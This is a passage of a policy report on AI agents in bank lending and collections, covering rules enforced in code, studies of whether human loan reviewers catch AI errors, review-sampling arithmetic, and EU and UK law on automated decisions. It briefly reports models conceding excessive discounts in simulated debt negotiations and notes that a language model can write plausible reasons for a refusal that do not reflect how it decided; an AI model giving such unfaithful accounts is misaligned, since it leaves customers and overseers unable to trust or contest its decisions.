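Human approval can also add variation. If the agent recommends the same plan for two similar borrowers, but officers with different standards review the two cases, one borrower may get the plan and the other a refusal. Researchers have studied the separate question of whether reviewers in lending correct a model's bias or add their own.

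### Fixed rules around the model

Banks can reduce variation by enforcing some rules in code instead of leaving them to the model. In τ-bench, for example, the exchange tool returns an error if the order has not arrived, so no customer can talk the agent into exchanging it. Other rules, such as how many bags an airline passenger may check for free, exist only in the written policy, and the agent can get those wrong.

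For payment pauses, a bank could let the agent collect the facts and have a separate program check the arrears, the income and any earlier pauses. The program would return the plans the borrower qualifies for, and the agent could offer only those. The program could also cap what the agent may concede, for instance at one waived late fee a year. This would largely prevent the excessive discounts that models gave in the simulated debt negotiations, and a persuasive borrower could no longer get a three-month pause when a shy borrower in the same situation gets one month.

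Rules in code cannot correct facts that the agent has recorded wrongly. If one borrower writes that her hours are "down for now" and another that work is "unpredictable", the agent might record a temporary drop in income for the first and an unstable income for the second. The program would then apply the same rule to both and give them different plans. The agent should read the facts back to the borrower before it runs the check, and the bank should keep the borrower's original words with the result.

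They also don't stop an agent from choosing the wrong option among several permitted ones. In 2024, GPT-4o picked the wrong lamp for a customer, though the exchange was valid. The equivalent in a bank would be giving a three-month payment pause to someone who needed a longer loan with smaller instalments. Clearer policy documents may help. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) notes that in customer support, the quality of the document search often matters more than the choice of model.

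A strict rule can also treat borrowers unfairly, because someone who misses the income limit by $10 gets the same refusal as someone who misses it by $1,000. Cases near a limit are good ones to send to an officer.

Finally, limiting what the agent may offer doesn't help a borrower if the agent offers her no plan at all. The bank can check eligibility automatically whenever an account falls into arrears and tell the borrower in writing which plans she qualifies for, whatever the agent said in the chat.

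## Do human reviewers catch the errors? The evidence from lending

Banks that require an officer to approve an AI agent's decisions expect the officer to catch its errors. Experiments in lending suggest that officers will miss many of them and may also overturn some correct decisions. Reviewers were more useful when they had information the AI lacked, for example from talking to the applicant.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

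The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals resist biased advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and the human resources staff chose whom to hire.

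The applicants were 528 members of the public who, a few months earlier, had each received a loan of 100 points, worth about €4.30. The loan grew to 300 points, and they could choose how much to repay. They also spent five minutes adding up numbers, which served as the "job" in the hiring task.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair, knowing only the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. A banker's pay depended on what one of the chosen applicants had repaid.

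One group of professionals decided alone. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from an AI that used both and favored men strongly and Germans more mildly. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and they rated the two as equally fair. They did not defer much to either. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The bankers' results show what this cost them:

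| Points repaid per 100 lent | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The average applicant repaid 108 points, so the bankers did about as well as if they had chosen at random. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants.

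Participants who decided alone tended to favor women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German participants still favored Germans. With the discriminatory AI, participants chose fewer women and fewer Italians. The preference for women turned into one for men, according to the conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In the longer report, that reversal appears mainly among male participants.

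Participants often overruled the AI, but not because it was biased. When they rejected its advice, they relied on their own preferences, which they had stated before seeing any applicants. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. Participants also followed the discriminatory AI more often when it favored the same people they did.

The bankers who decided alone showed no bias by gender or nationality. The main results on bias with AI combine both professions, so they do not show how much the AI changed the bankers' decisions. The task was also artificial, since participants judged strangers from six facts with only a few euros at stake. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), an older loan-approval experiment, found that crowd workers with AI advice made fairer decisions than the AI alone, and that telling them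 about its bias helped. The JRC result therefore shows that professionals can follow biased advice even after a warning, but it does not show that they always will.

### When loan officers improved on the AI

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence, from real loans that a lender in China approved in 2024. The lender had let AI decide on small-business loans without human involvement from 2021 until mid-2023. Then regulators capped its interest rates and competition pushed it toward a wider range of businesses, so it brought loan officers back. For the 2024 loans, the AI recommended whether to lend, how much and at what rate. An officer then met the applicant online for about 30 minutes, made the final decision and wrote down the reasons.

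Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' changes made the loans more profitable, on average, than the AI's terms would have. Officers added more value when their notes contained information that is hard to find in a database, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why the cash flow looked odd. They added less during peak hours, around public holidays, when the borrower came from their hometown, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

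This study measured profit, and only on approved loans. It cannot show whether officers turned away businesses that would have repaid.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications in which people and an algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gain came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. Evaluators tended to make these when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. Seeing the reasons made evaluators' disagreements more accurate, but not much more frequent. They rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

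The amount of information reviewers had probably explains part of the difference between these results. The JRC's bankers saw the same few facts as the AI, so they had little to add except their own preferences. The Chinese officers could ask applicants questions. A collections officer who approves a payment plan after reading only the agent's summary is in a similar position to the JRC's bankers. If she can phone the borrower, she may learn something the summary left out, such as that the borrower's new job starts in March.

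### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Missed problems are the greater worry in collections. If the agent leaves a borrower's illness out of its summary, the officer has no obvious reason to question the plan.

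The JRC's participants ignored the AI too often for automation bias to explain their choices, but the bias depends on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people doing a labeling task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If an officer can approve a plan with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the bank should expect her to approve some bad plans.

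Overload makes this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. An agent also produces plans, messages and records faster than anyone can read them. Over the years, reviewers may lose the skill to judge its work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operator gets less practice as the machine does more, yet still has to take over when it fails. An officer who has spent two years only approving payment plans may struggle to work one out herself. Much of the evidence on agents that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from programmers, so the size of the effect in banks is unknown.

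Reviewers may also lack information, such as the attorneys' invoices in the Wells Fargo case. In follow-up interviews, the JRC's participants complained that nobody told them how their own decisions or the AI's had turned out. Without that feedback, a reviewer cannot learn which recommendations to doubt.

Some reviewers can see the problem but have little power or reason to act on it. The JRC's interviewees generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, they became more likely to overrule it. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank that pays reviewers based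 on the amount collected gives them a similar reason to avoid explanations. Reviewers also need the authority to change the result, which is part of the legal test of meaningful human involvement in the EU and the UK.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can themselves do harm. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the rules require, so the rules make flawed systems look legitimate and leave the flaws in place. They also let the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites his work for the finding that oversight often becomes "procedural rather than substantive".

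His argument applies easily to a bank. Suppose a bank knows that its agent misjudges the income of people with irregular work. The bank could fix the agent or stop using it for those borrowers, but if adding an approver satisfies the regulator, the bank has less reason to do either. When a borrower then gets a plan she can't afford, the bank can blame the officer who approved it.

Green's objection applies most strongly to human review that nobody has tested. Lu's loan evaluators and the Chinese officers did improve decisions, so it would go too far to say that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control that needs testing. A bank can test its reviewers by adding drafts with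 known errors to an officer's queue, counting how many she stops, and making sure that none reaches a customer.

### Designs that help

The best-supported design gives reviewers both plenty of information about the case and the AI's reasons. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company and found that evaluators made significantly better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both.

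The mere presence of an explanation can lead people to trust an AI's answer too much. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. "Monthly pay fell from $2,900 to $1,900 in May", with a link to the payslip, is therefore a better explanation than "High affordability risk", because an officer can check it in seconds.

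Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. This takes longer because the officer has to work through the case herself, so a bank might reserve it for repossessions and other decisions that are hard to undo. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should record their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone should audit a sample of the agreements. If reviewers had to explain only their disagreements, agreeing would always be less work. The JRC's results suggest auditing the disagreements too, since reviewers' own preferences enter the decision when they disagree with the AI.

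Simpler advice can also help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 150 loan specialists judge simplified versions of real applications. Some saw the AI's exact risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above or below 50%. Decisions made with the simpler advice were 4 percentage points more accurate than those made with the exact score, and about 7% faster. They were also 6 points more accurate than decisions made without AI. But the specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI already had, so the best they could do was follow it well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that simpler advice helps people catch the AI's mistakes, and such advice might hide the doubtful cases near the threshold.

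### What full review and sampling catch

Even good reviewers need time, so a bank has to choose which decisions they review. Suppose its AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. Each review takes five minutes, and reviewers catch half of the errors in the decisions they check.

| Decisions reviewed | Hours a day | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 833 | 100 | 100 |
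| A random 5% | 42 | 5 | 195 |

If each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, full review takes about 139 people and the sample takes seven.

Reviewing a sample of decisions can reveal patterns of error, but it does little to protect individual customers. Each review has a 1% chance of finding an error (2% times one half), so a bank that does 500 reviews a day has about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one error that day (1 minus 0.99 to the 500th power). But a customer with a wrong decision has only a 1 in 40 chance that a reviewer will correct it.

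Reviewers need to see several similar errors to recognize a pattern, though. If 40 of the 200 errors have the same cause, such as misreading weekly wages as monthly, reviewers will find about one of them a day in the sample. An attentive team could notice the connection within a week or two, and correcting the cause would help far more customers than correcting only the sampled errors.

The calculation assumes that errors fall randomly across the decisions and that reviewers are equally good at catching every kind. Neither is likely. If reviewers never see the attorneys' invoices, they will catch none of the errors in the fees, however many files they read. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer is as alert on her hundredth case as on her first, which is least plausible when the bank reviews everything. Finally, it assumes that the bank finds the errors in its sample early enough to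 correct them.

The most important assumption is that reviewers never change a correct decision. Under full review they see 9,800 correct decisions a day. If they wrongly change 1% of those, they create 98 new errors while correcting 100. The bank would be paying for 833 hours of work a day to end up with 198 errors instead of 200. It needs to measure how often its reviewers change correct decisions as well as how often they catch the AI's errors.

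Review by exception can catch many more errors than reviewing a random sample. If a trigger picks out 500 decisions that contain half of all the errors, reviewers can correct 50 errors in the same 42 hours. The bank still needs some random sampling to find errors the trigger misses.

### Is an autonomous agent safer than an approver?

Some companies that sell AI agents argue that a well-tested agent is safer on its own than with a person approving its drafts. Shew makes this case in *AI copilot vs autonomous agent* for Gradient Labs, which sells to banks and lenders. She argues that reviewers get tired and start to approve drafts without reading them, especially when the drafts are usually right, while an agent's built-in checks work the same way on every case at any hour. She gives the example of an employee who approves a reply telling a customer that her account is under investigation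 for fraud, a disclosure that can be a crime in the UK. Gradient Labs' agents run more than 20 automatic checks on each response and pass ambiguous or high-stakes cases to a person.

She is right that routine approval is weak and that banks should compare an agent with their actual staff instead of a perfect reviewer. But most of the safeguards she describes do not require autonomy. A bank could run the same 20 checks on a draft before an employee sees it. The proper comparison is therefore between an agent with those checks and the same agent with those checks and an approver. Adding the approver makes things worse only if the approver's wrong changes and delays do more harm than the review prevents. That can happen, as the arithmetic above shows, but the Chinese lender's officers added value even though the AI they were correcting had previously made decisions alone.

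Shew reports that her company's agents resolve about 60% of cases on the first day and 80–90% in mature deployments, with higher customer satisfaction than human teams on frontline work. She gives no rates of error or harm. Her claim that an agent is safer without a human approver is plausible for simple, frequent requests, where an approver has little to add and the customer benefits from a quick answer. The claim has much less support for hardship decisions, where a conversation may reveal something missing from the file.

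A bank could settle the question for its own customers with a randomized trial. It would run the same agent with the same checks on both groups of cases, and require prior human approval in only one. Experts would then rework the cases from the original records without knowing which group they came from. They would need to count wrongful refusals and plans the agent should have offered but didn't, and weigh serious errors more heavily than trivial ones. The bank would also record how long customers waited and whether borrowers kept up with their plans months later. It should report the results separately for people who are ill, bereaved or not fluent in the bank's language.

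To distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 1%, the trial would need roughly 2,300 cases in each group. If an expert takes 20 minutes per case, that is about 1,500 hours, which is less work than two days of reviewing every case in the example above. Su (2025) registered a trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, that gives an AI assistant to a random group of a bank's loan officers, with the intervention due to end in September 2026. It compares officers with and without the assistant, so it will not show how the AI would do alone. A bank that tests the AI alone should start with decisions it can easily reverse, such as waiving a late fee, because half of the customers in the trial will have no approver to catch a mistake.

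## European Union: the right to have a person intervene

EU law gives bank customers several rights to involve a person, but most of them apply only if the customer asks. The broadest, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that software makes alone. The UK has replaced its version with a more permissive rule. Two newer directives cover people who apply for credit or buy financial services online, and the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some lending systems.

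### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 describes a "right not to be subject to" certain automated decisions, which sounds as if the customer has to object first. She does not. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a bank can breach it even if nobody complains. It applies when all of these conditions hold:

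- there is a decision about a person
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's finances or reliability
- the decision has a legal effect on her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change the result provides meaningful oversight. An officer who approves every refusal without reading it doesn't meet that standard, even if the officer's name is on the file.

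The autonomy levels match this test only loosely. A decision that an agent makes at L5 is solely automated, but so is a loan refusal by a fixed rule with almost no autonomy. A decision at L4 may or may not be solely automated, depending on whether an officer has to approve it and how carefully she reviews it.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling their contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The GDPR sets no minimum sum of money for it, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

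### Exceptions and safeguards

A bank may let software make such a decision alone if one of these exceptions applies:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards
- the customer has given explicit consent.

Lenders will usually rely on the contract exception, but under the 2018 guidelines a fully automated decision is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would also work. A bank can argue that it has no practical alternative if it receives 50,000 requests a day, but not if it receives 50. Consent is a weak basis in collections because it has to be freely given, and a borrower who is afraid of losing her car may feel unable to refuse. Her consent would be more convincing if she could choose to have an officer decide instead and get an answer about as quickly.

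Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If the bank relies on a law instead, that law must guarantee the same rights. The bank may therefore act first and involve a person later, if the customer asks.

The rules are stricter for health data and other sensitive information. Software may base a decision of this kind on such data only with the customer's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This matters in collections because borrowers often miss payments when they are ill. If a borrower writes that she is having chemotherapy, the contract exception doesn't allow an AI agent to use that fact to decide on its own whether to pause her payments. The simplest solution is to send her case to an officer, though the bank still needs a lawful basis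 for using the health data.

### A reminder, a refused plan and a frozen account

An ordinary reminder about a missed instalment does not affect the borrower significantly, so an agent can send it without review. But some letters that look like reminders have legal consequences. Under the German law that the Court quoted in the SCHUFA case, an unpaid debt could count toward a credit agency's score if, for example, the lender had sent two formal written notices, the first at least four weeks earlier. The lender also had to warn the borrower, and the borrower must not have disputed the debt. A bank should therefore classify its messages by legal effect and have staff check cases where the next letter would have one.

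A refused payment plan is harder to classify. The bank could argue that a refusal has no legal effect because the loan terms stay the same, but it can still affect the borrower significantly if it makes her default and lose her car. That is at least as serious as being turned down for a new loan. The Court has not ruled on payment plans. A cautious bank would assume that Article 22 covers a refusal that leaves a borrower unable to keep up her payments, but not a refusal to move a due date by two days.

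Article 22 is less useful to a borrower whose agent never mentions a payment pause. The Court interprets "decision" broadly, but it may be hard to find any decision in a conversation where nobody raised the subject. She would have a better argument if the bank's records showed that the software had checked her eligibility and screened her out.

Freezing a whole account can easily affect a customer significantly, as it did at Bank of America. The GDPR's introductory recitals mention fraud monitoring as something a law may authorize. But that law must also protect the customer, so a bank's duty to look for fraud doesn't by itself allow it to freeze accounts automatically. A short hold on one suspicious transfer is easier to defend.

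The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets banks use AI in money-laundering checks but requires meaningful human intervention in decisions on whether to take on or keep a customer. A bank could then still let an AI agent close a false alert, but not let it close a customer's account over suspected money laundering by itself.

### When a score is already the decision

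The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

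The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

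The ruling still allowed credit scores, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions, and the Court left it to the German court to check whether German law provided a valid one. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the score. A lender that weighs a score against other evidence and regularly departs from it could therefore get a different result.

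The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't directly settle cases where a bank's own agent makes a recommendation and the bank's own officer approves it. There is no similar gap when a single bank does both, because it holds all the information and answers for the whole decision. But the court's reasoning makes it risky to rely on nominal approval. If officers almost always refuse a plan when the agent recommends refusal, a court could easily conclude that the agent made the decision.

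Overall agreement rates can hide that officers never overturn refusals. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests for a payment plan and recommends accepting 900 and refusing 100. Officers reverse 20 of the acceptances and none of the refusals. They have changed 2% of the results, which looks like genuine review, yet no borrower has received a plan that the agent recommended refusing. The bank should look at the 100 recommended refusals separately.

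Even there, few changes don't prove that the officers are careless, since a careful officer would also agree with an agent that is nearly always right. Planting errors in their queue would help the bank tell careful officers from careless ones.

### What the bank has to explain

A customer can contest a decision only if she knows the reasons for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman, CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked why, the credit agency sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

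The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A bank could tell a borrower, for example, "We would have offered you the six-month plan if your monthly income had been €150 higher."

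A bank can easily establish why it refused a customer if a fixed program checks eligibility, but this is harder if a language model weighs the whole conversation. The model can write a plausible reason afterwards, but that reason may not describe how it reached its answer. A bank that can't establish the actual grounds for a refusal should not let the model refuse anyone by itself.

A bank can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

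### Is Article 22 about to change?

Article 22 still applies in its original form, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also make clear that a bank can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would remove the main obstacle to automated refusals under a loan contract, but customers would keep the right to challenge them.

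The member states appear to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their draft from early 2026 no longer seemed to include them. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. A summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22.

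The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position by then, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and the final text depends on negotiations between Parliament and the Council. A more permissive rule is possible but looks less likely than it did a year ago, so a bank should plan for the current one.

### New rights for credit applicants

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) goes further than Article 22 for consumer credit. Its Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, so the customer keeps her rights even if an employee made the final decision. She can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also give her point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her application,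 it must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

Under Article 22, a bank benefits from arguing that an officer took part in the decision. The directive removes much of this incentive to add a nominal approver, because the applicant can ask for a person to intervene whether or not an officer took part.

Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. The older rules largely continue for loans taken out before that date. Directives work through national laws, so the law that applies to a customer is her own country's version. The directive does not cover mortgages.

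The right in Article 18 also does little for a borrower who has already missed a payment, because it covers the assessment before a credit agreement, and a simple payment pause is not a new agreement. But if the bank and the borrower agree to increase the total amount of credit significantly, perhaps by rolling her arrears into a larger loan, the bank must assess her creditworthiness again, and she can ask for a person to review an automated assessment. A separate article requires lenders to show reasonable forbearance, where appropriate, before they start enforcement, but it doesn't give the borrower a right to have a person decide on forbearance.

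### Reaching a person instead of a chatbot

*Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), also from the European Parliament and Council, covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as online or by phone. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. If the seller uses an online tool such as a chatbot or automated advice, the customer can ask for a person before she signs, to help her understand what the contract would mean for her finances. Mason Hayes & Curran (2026), an Irish law firm, describes Ireland's version as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot.

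After the customer has signed, the right is much weaker. Lexgo, a legal news site, explains that she can then obtain human intervention only if it is justifiable, and that a more specific law covering the product takes precedence over the directive. A borrower asking a chatbot why her instalment went up therefore can't be sure that she has the right to a human. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the Commission's review found no cross-sector right to insist on a human instead of a chatbot.

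A bank could meet its legal duties by giving new customers an easy way to reach staff while leaving existing borrowers with a chatbot. That would be a poor design, because a borrower facing repossession needs help more urgently than a customer choosing a savings account.

### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which companies may use if they meet certain requirements. These include systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those meant to detect financial fraud. In May 2026 the European Commission published the non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Secure Privacy (2026), which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

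| What the bank's system is meant to do | High-risk as a creditworthiness system, according to the draft? |
|---|---|
| Score applicants for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Detect forged payslips or other financial fraud | No, if that is its main purpose |
| Screen for money laundering | No, unless it is also meant to assess creditworthiness |
| Explain an application form or handle complaints about a loan decision | No, if it does not assess creditworthiness |
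| Track early signs of default solely for the bank's own risk management | No |
| Collect late payments | Not addressed |

The Act classifies a system by its purpose, so putting a person in charge does not change the classification. It exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, which makes the exemption of little use for credit scoring.

An ordinary customer service agent therefore falls outside the high-risk list. So does a collections agent that sends reminders and takes payments, because collections itself is not on the list.

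It is less clear whether an agent that decides who gets a payment plan is high-risk. The draft defines a creditworthiness evaluation as assessing a person's ability and willingness to meet their payment obligations, including for credit already granted. Read literally, that could include estimating whether a borrower can afford €200 a month. But the Act lists these systems because they affect access to essential services, and this borrower already has her loan. The classification is more likely to apply if the agent can also extend her credit or lend her more. Until the Commission clarifies this, a bank would be wise to treat an agent that assesses affordability as high-risk and a reminder agent as outside the list.

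The draft treats several agents as a single system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, for example when one chats with the borrower, a second estimates her income and a third scores her for a new loan. A bank that wants to keep its chatbot outside the high-risk rules therefore has to separate it properly from the lending decision.

A service or collections agent can also be high-risk if it recognises emotions, because emotion recognition is on the list too. An agent that infers distress from a caller's voice would probably qualify, but one that looks for words such as "hospital" in her messages would not, because the Act's definition depends on biometric data. Banks that want to detect vulnerable customers therefore have a legal reason to start with what customers say and write.

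### Oversight and the bank's duties

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop the system. The oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each credit decision. A bank could in principle satisfy it with live supervision, provided that the supervisors can detect problems and intervene. But complying with the AI Act doesn't exempt a bank from Article 22 of the GDPR. A well-supervised system that refuses loans by itself must still fall under one of that article's three exceptions, and the bank's customers can still demand human intervention.

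A bank that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" under the Act. It must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell customers that it is using the system in decisions about them. Before it first uses AI to assess creditworthiness, it must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own system also has the maker's duties.

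### When the AI Act's rules apply

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July, postponed the duties for high-risk lending systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed, so banks should not plan on another extension.

The delay does not apply to chatbots, as Clancy (2026) notes in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Since 2 August 2026, AI systems that deal directly with people have had to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* advises that automated phone lines disclose this at the start of a call and repeat it during longer calls. Disclosure could make AI callers less effective at collecting debts if borrowers react like the customers in the 2019 loan-renewal experiment, who were much less likely to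 buy once they knew they were talking to a machine.

Systems already in use before December 2027 fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500. A traditional scoring model could therefore remain exempt for years. Banks that build lending agents on a supplier's language model can be much less sure of an exemption, because the supplier may replace the model several times a year and it isn't yet clear whether a new version alone would count as a significant design change. A bank that launches a lending agent in 2027 should build in the oversight and logging from the start, since adding them later could mean redesigning the agent while customers are using it.

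## United Kingdom: automated decisions allowed, with a named manager responsible

Since 5 February 2026, UK data protection law has let banks leave most decisions that significantly affect a customer to software, provided the customer can find out about the decision and have a person reconsider it. Financial regulation adds duties that apply whether a person or software decides. A bank has to aim for good outcomes for customers, treat borrowers in arrears with forbearance, keep its main services running and name the senior managers who are responsible for each area of its business. Regulators wrote these duties before AI agents arrived, and people disagree about how much detail regulators should now add.

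### What replaced Article 22

After Brexit the UK kept its own version of the EU's data protection regulation, including Article 22, which let software make a significant decision alone only under one of three exceptions: contract, legal authorization or explicit consent. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which drop this requirement for decisions that use only ordinary personal data. A bank still needs a general legal ground for using the data, but its legitimate interest in recovering a debt can be enough if the borrower's interests don't outweigh it.

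Article 22A keeps the test of whether a decision is significant and solely automated. It adds that anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

Article 22B keeps two restrictions, the first of which covers health data and other sensitive information. If a borrower mentions her chemotherapy, an agent can use that fact to decide alone on a payment pause if she has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for her contract or have a basis in law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. One such interest under UK law is protecting the finances of people whose illness makes them less able to protect themselves, but the bank can rely on it only if it has a good reason for not asking for consent. As in the EU, it is simpler for the bank to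 have an officer make the decision.

The second restriction concerns "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of approved purposes, such as preventing crime. A bank can normally rely on these without weighing them against the customer's interests, but it cannot rely on them for a significant decision that software makes alone. A bank that lets software freeze accounts on its own to stop fraud therefore needs a different legal ground.

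Under Article 22C, a bank that makes a solely automated decision must tell the customer about it and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, the government can add to these safeguards and define meaningful human involvement more closely, if Parliament approves. For example, regulations could specify whether a ten-second approval counts.

### A regulator's draft on human involvement

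The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces these articles. It formally became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026 but still uses the initials ICO. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May. The final version was due in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on the subject as forthcoming on 13 November. The draft sets out the regulator's reading of the law, which a court could interpret differently. The ICO must also write a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

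The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires a reviewer to look at every decision before the bank applies it, while it can still change. Occasional spot checks are not enough. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, an understanding of the system's limits and the relevant facts of the case. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as review.

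Most of the oversight a bank might arrange would struggle to meet that test. If a team leader reads 5% of an agent's refusals, the other 95% are still solely automated. Live supervision would usually fail too, because the supervisor watches the system without considering each case. The bank can still use these weaker forms of oversight, but it must then give the customer the safeguards in Article 22C.

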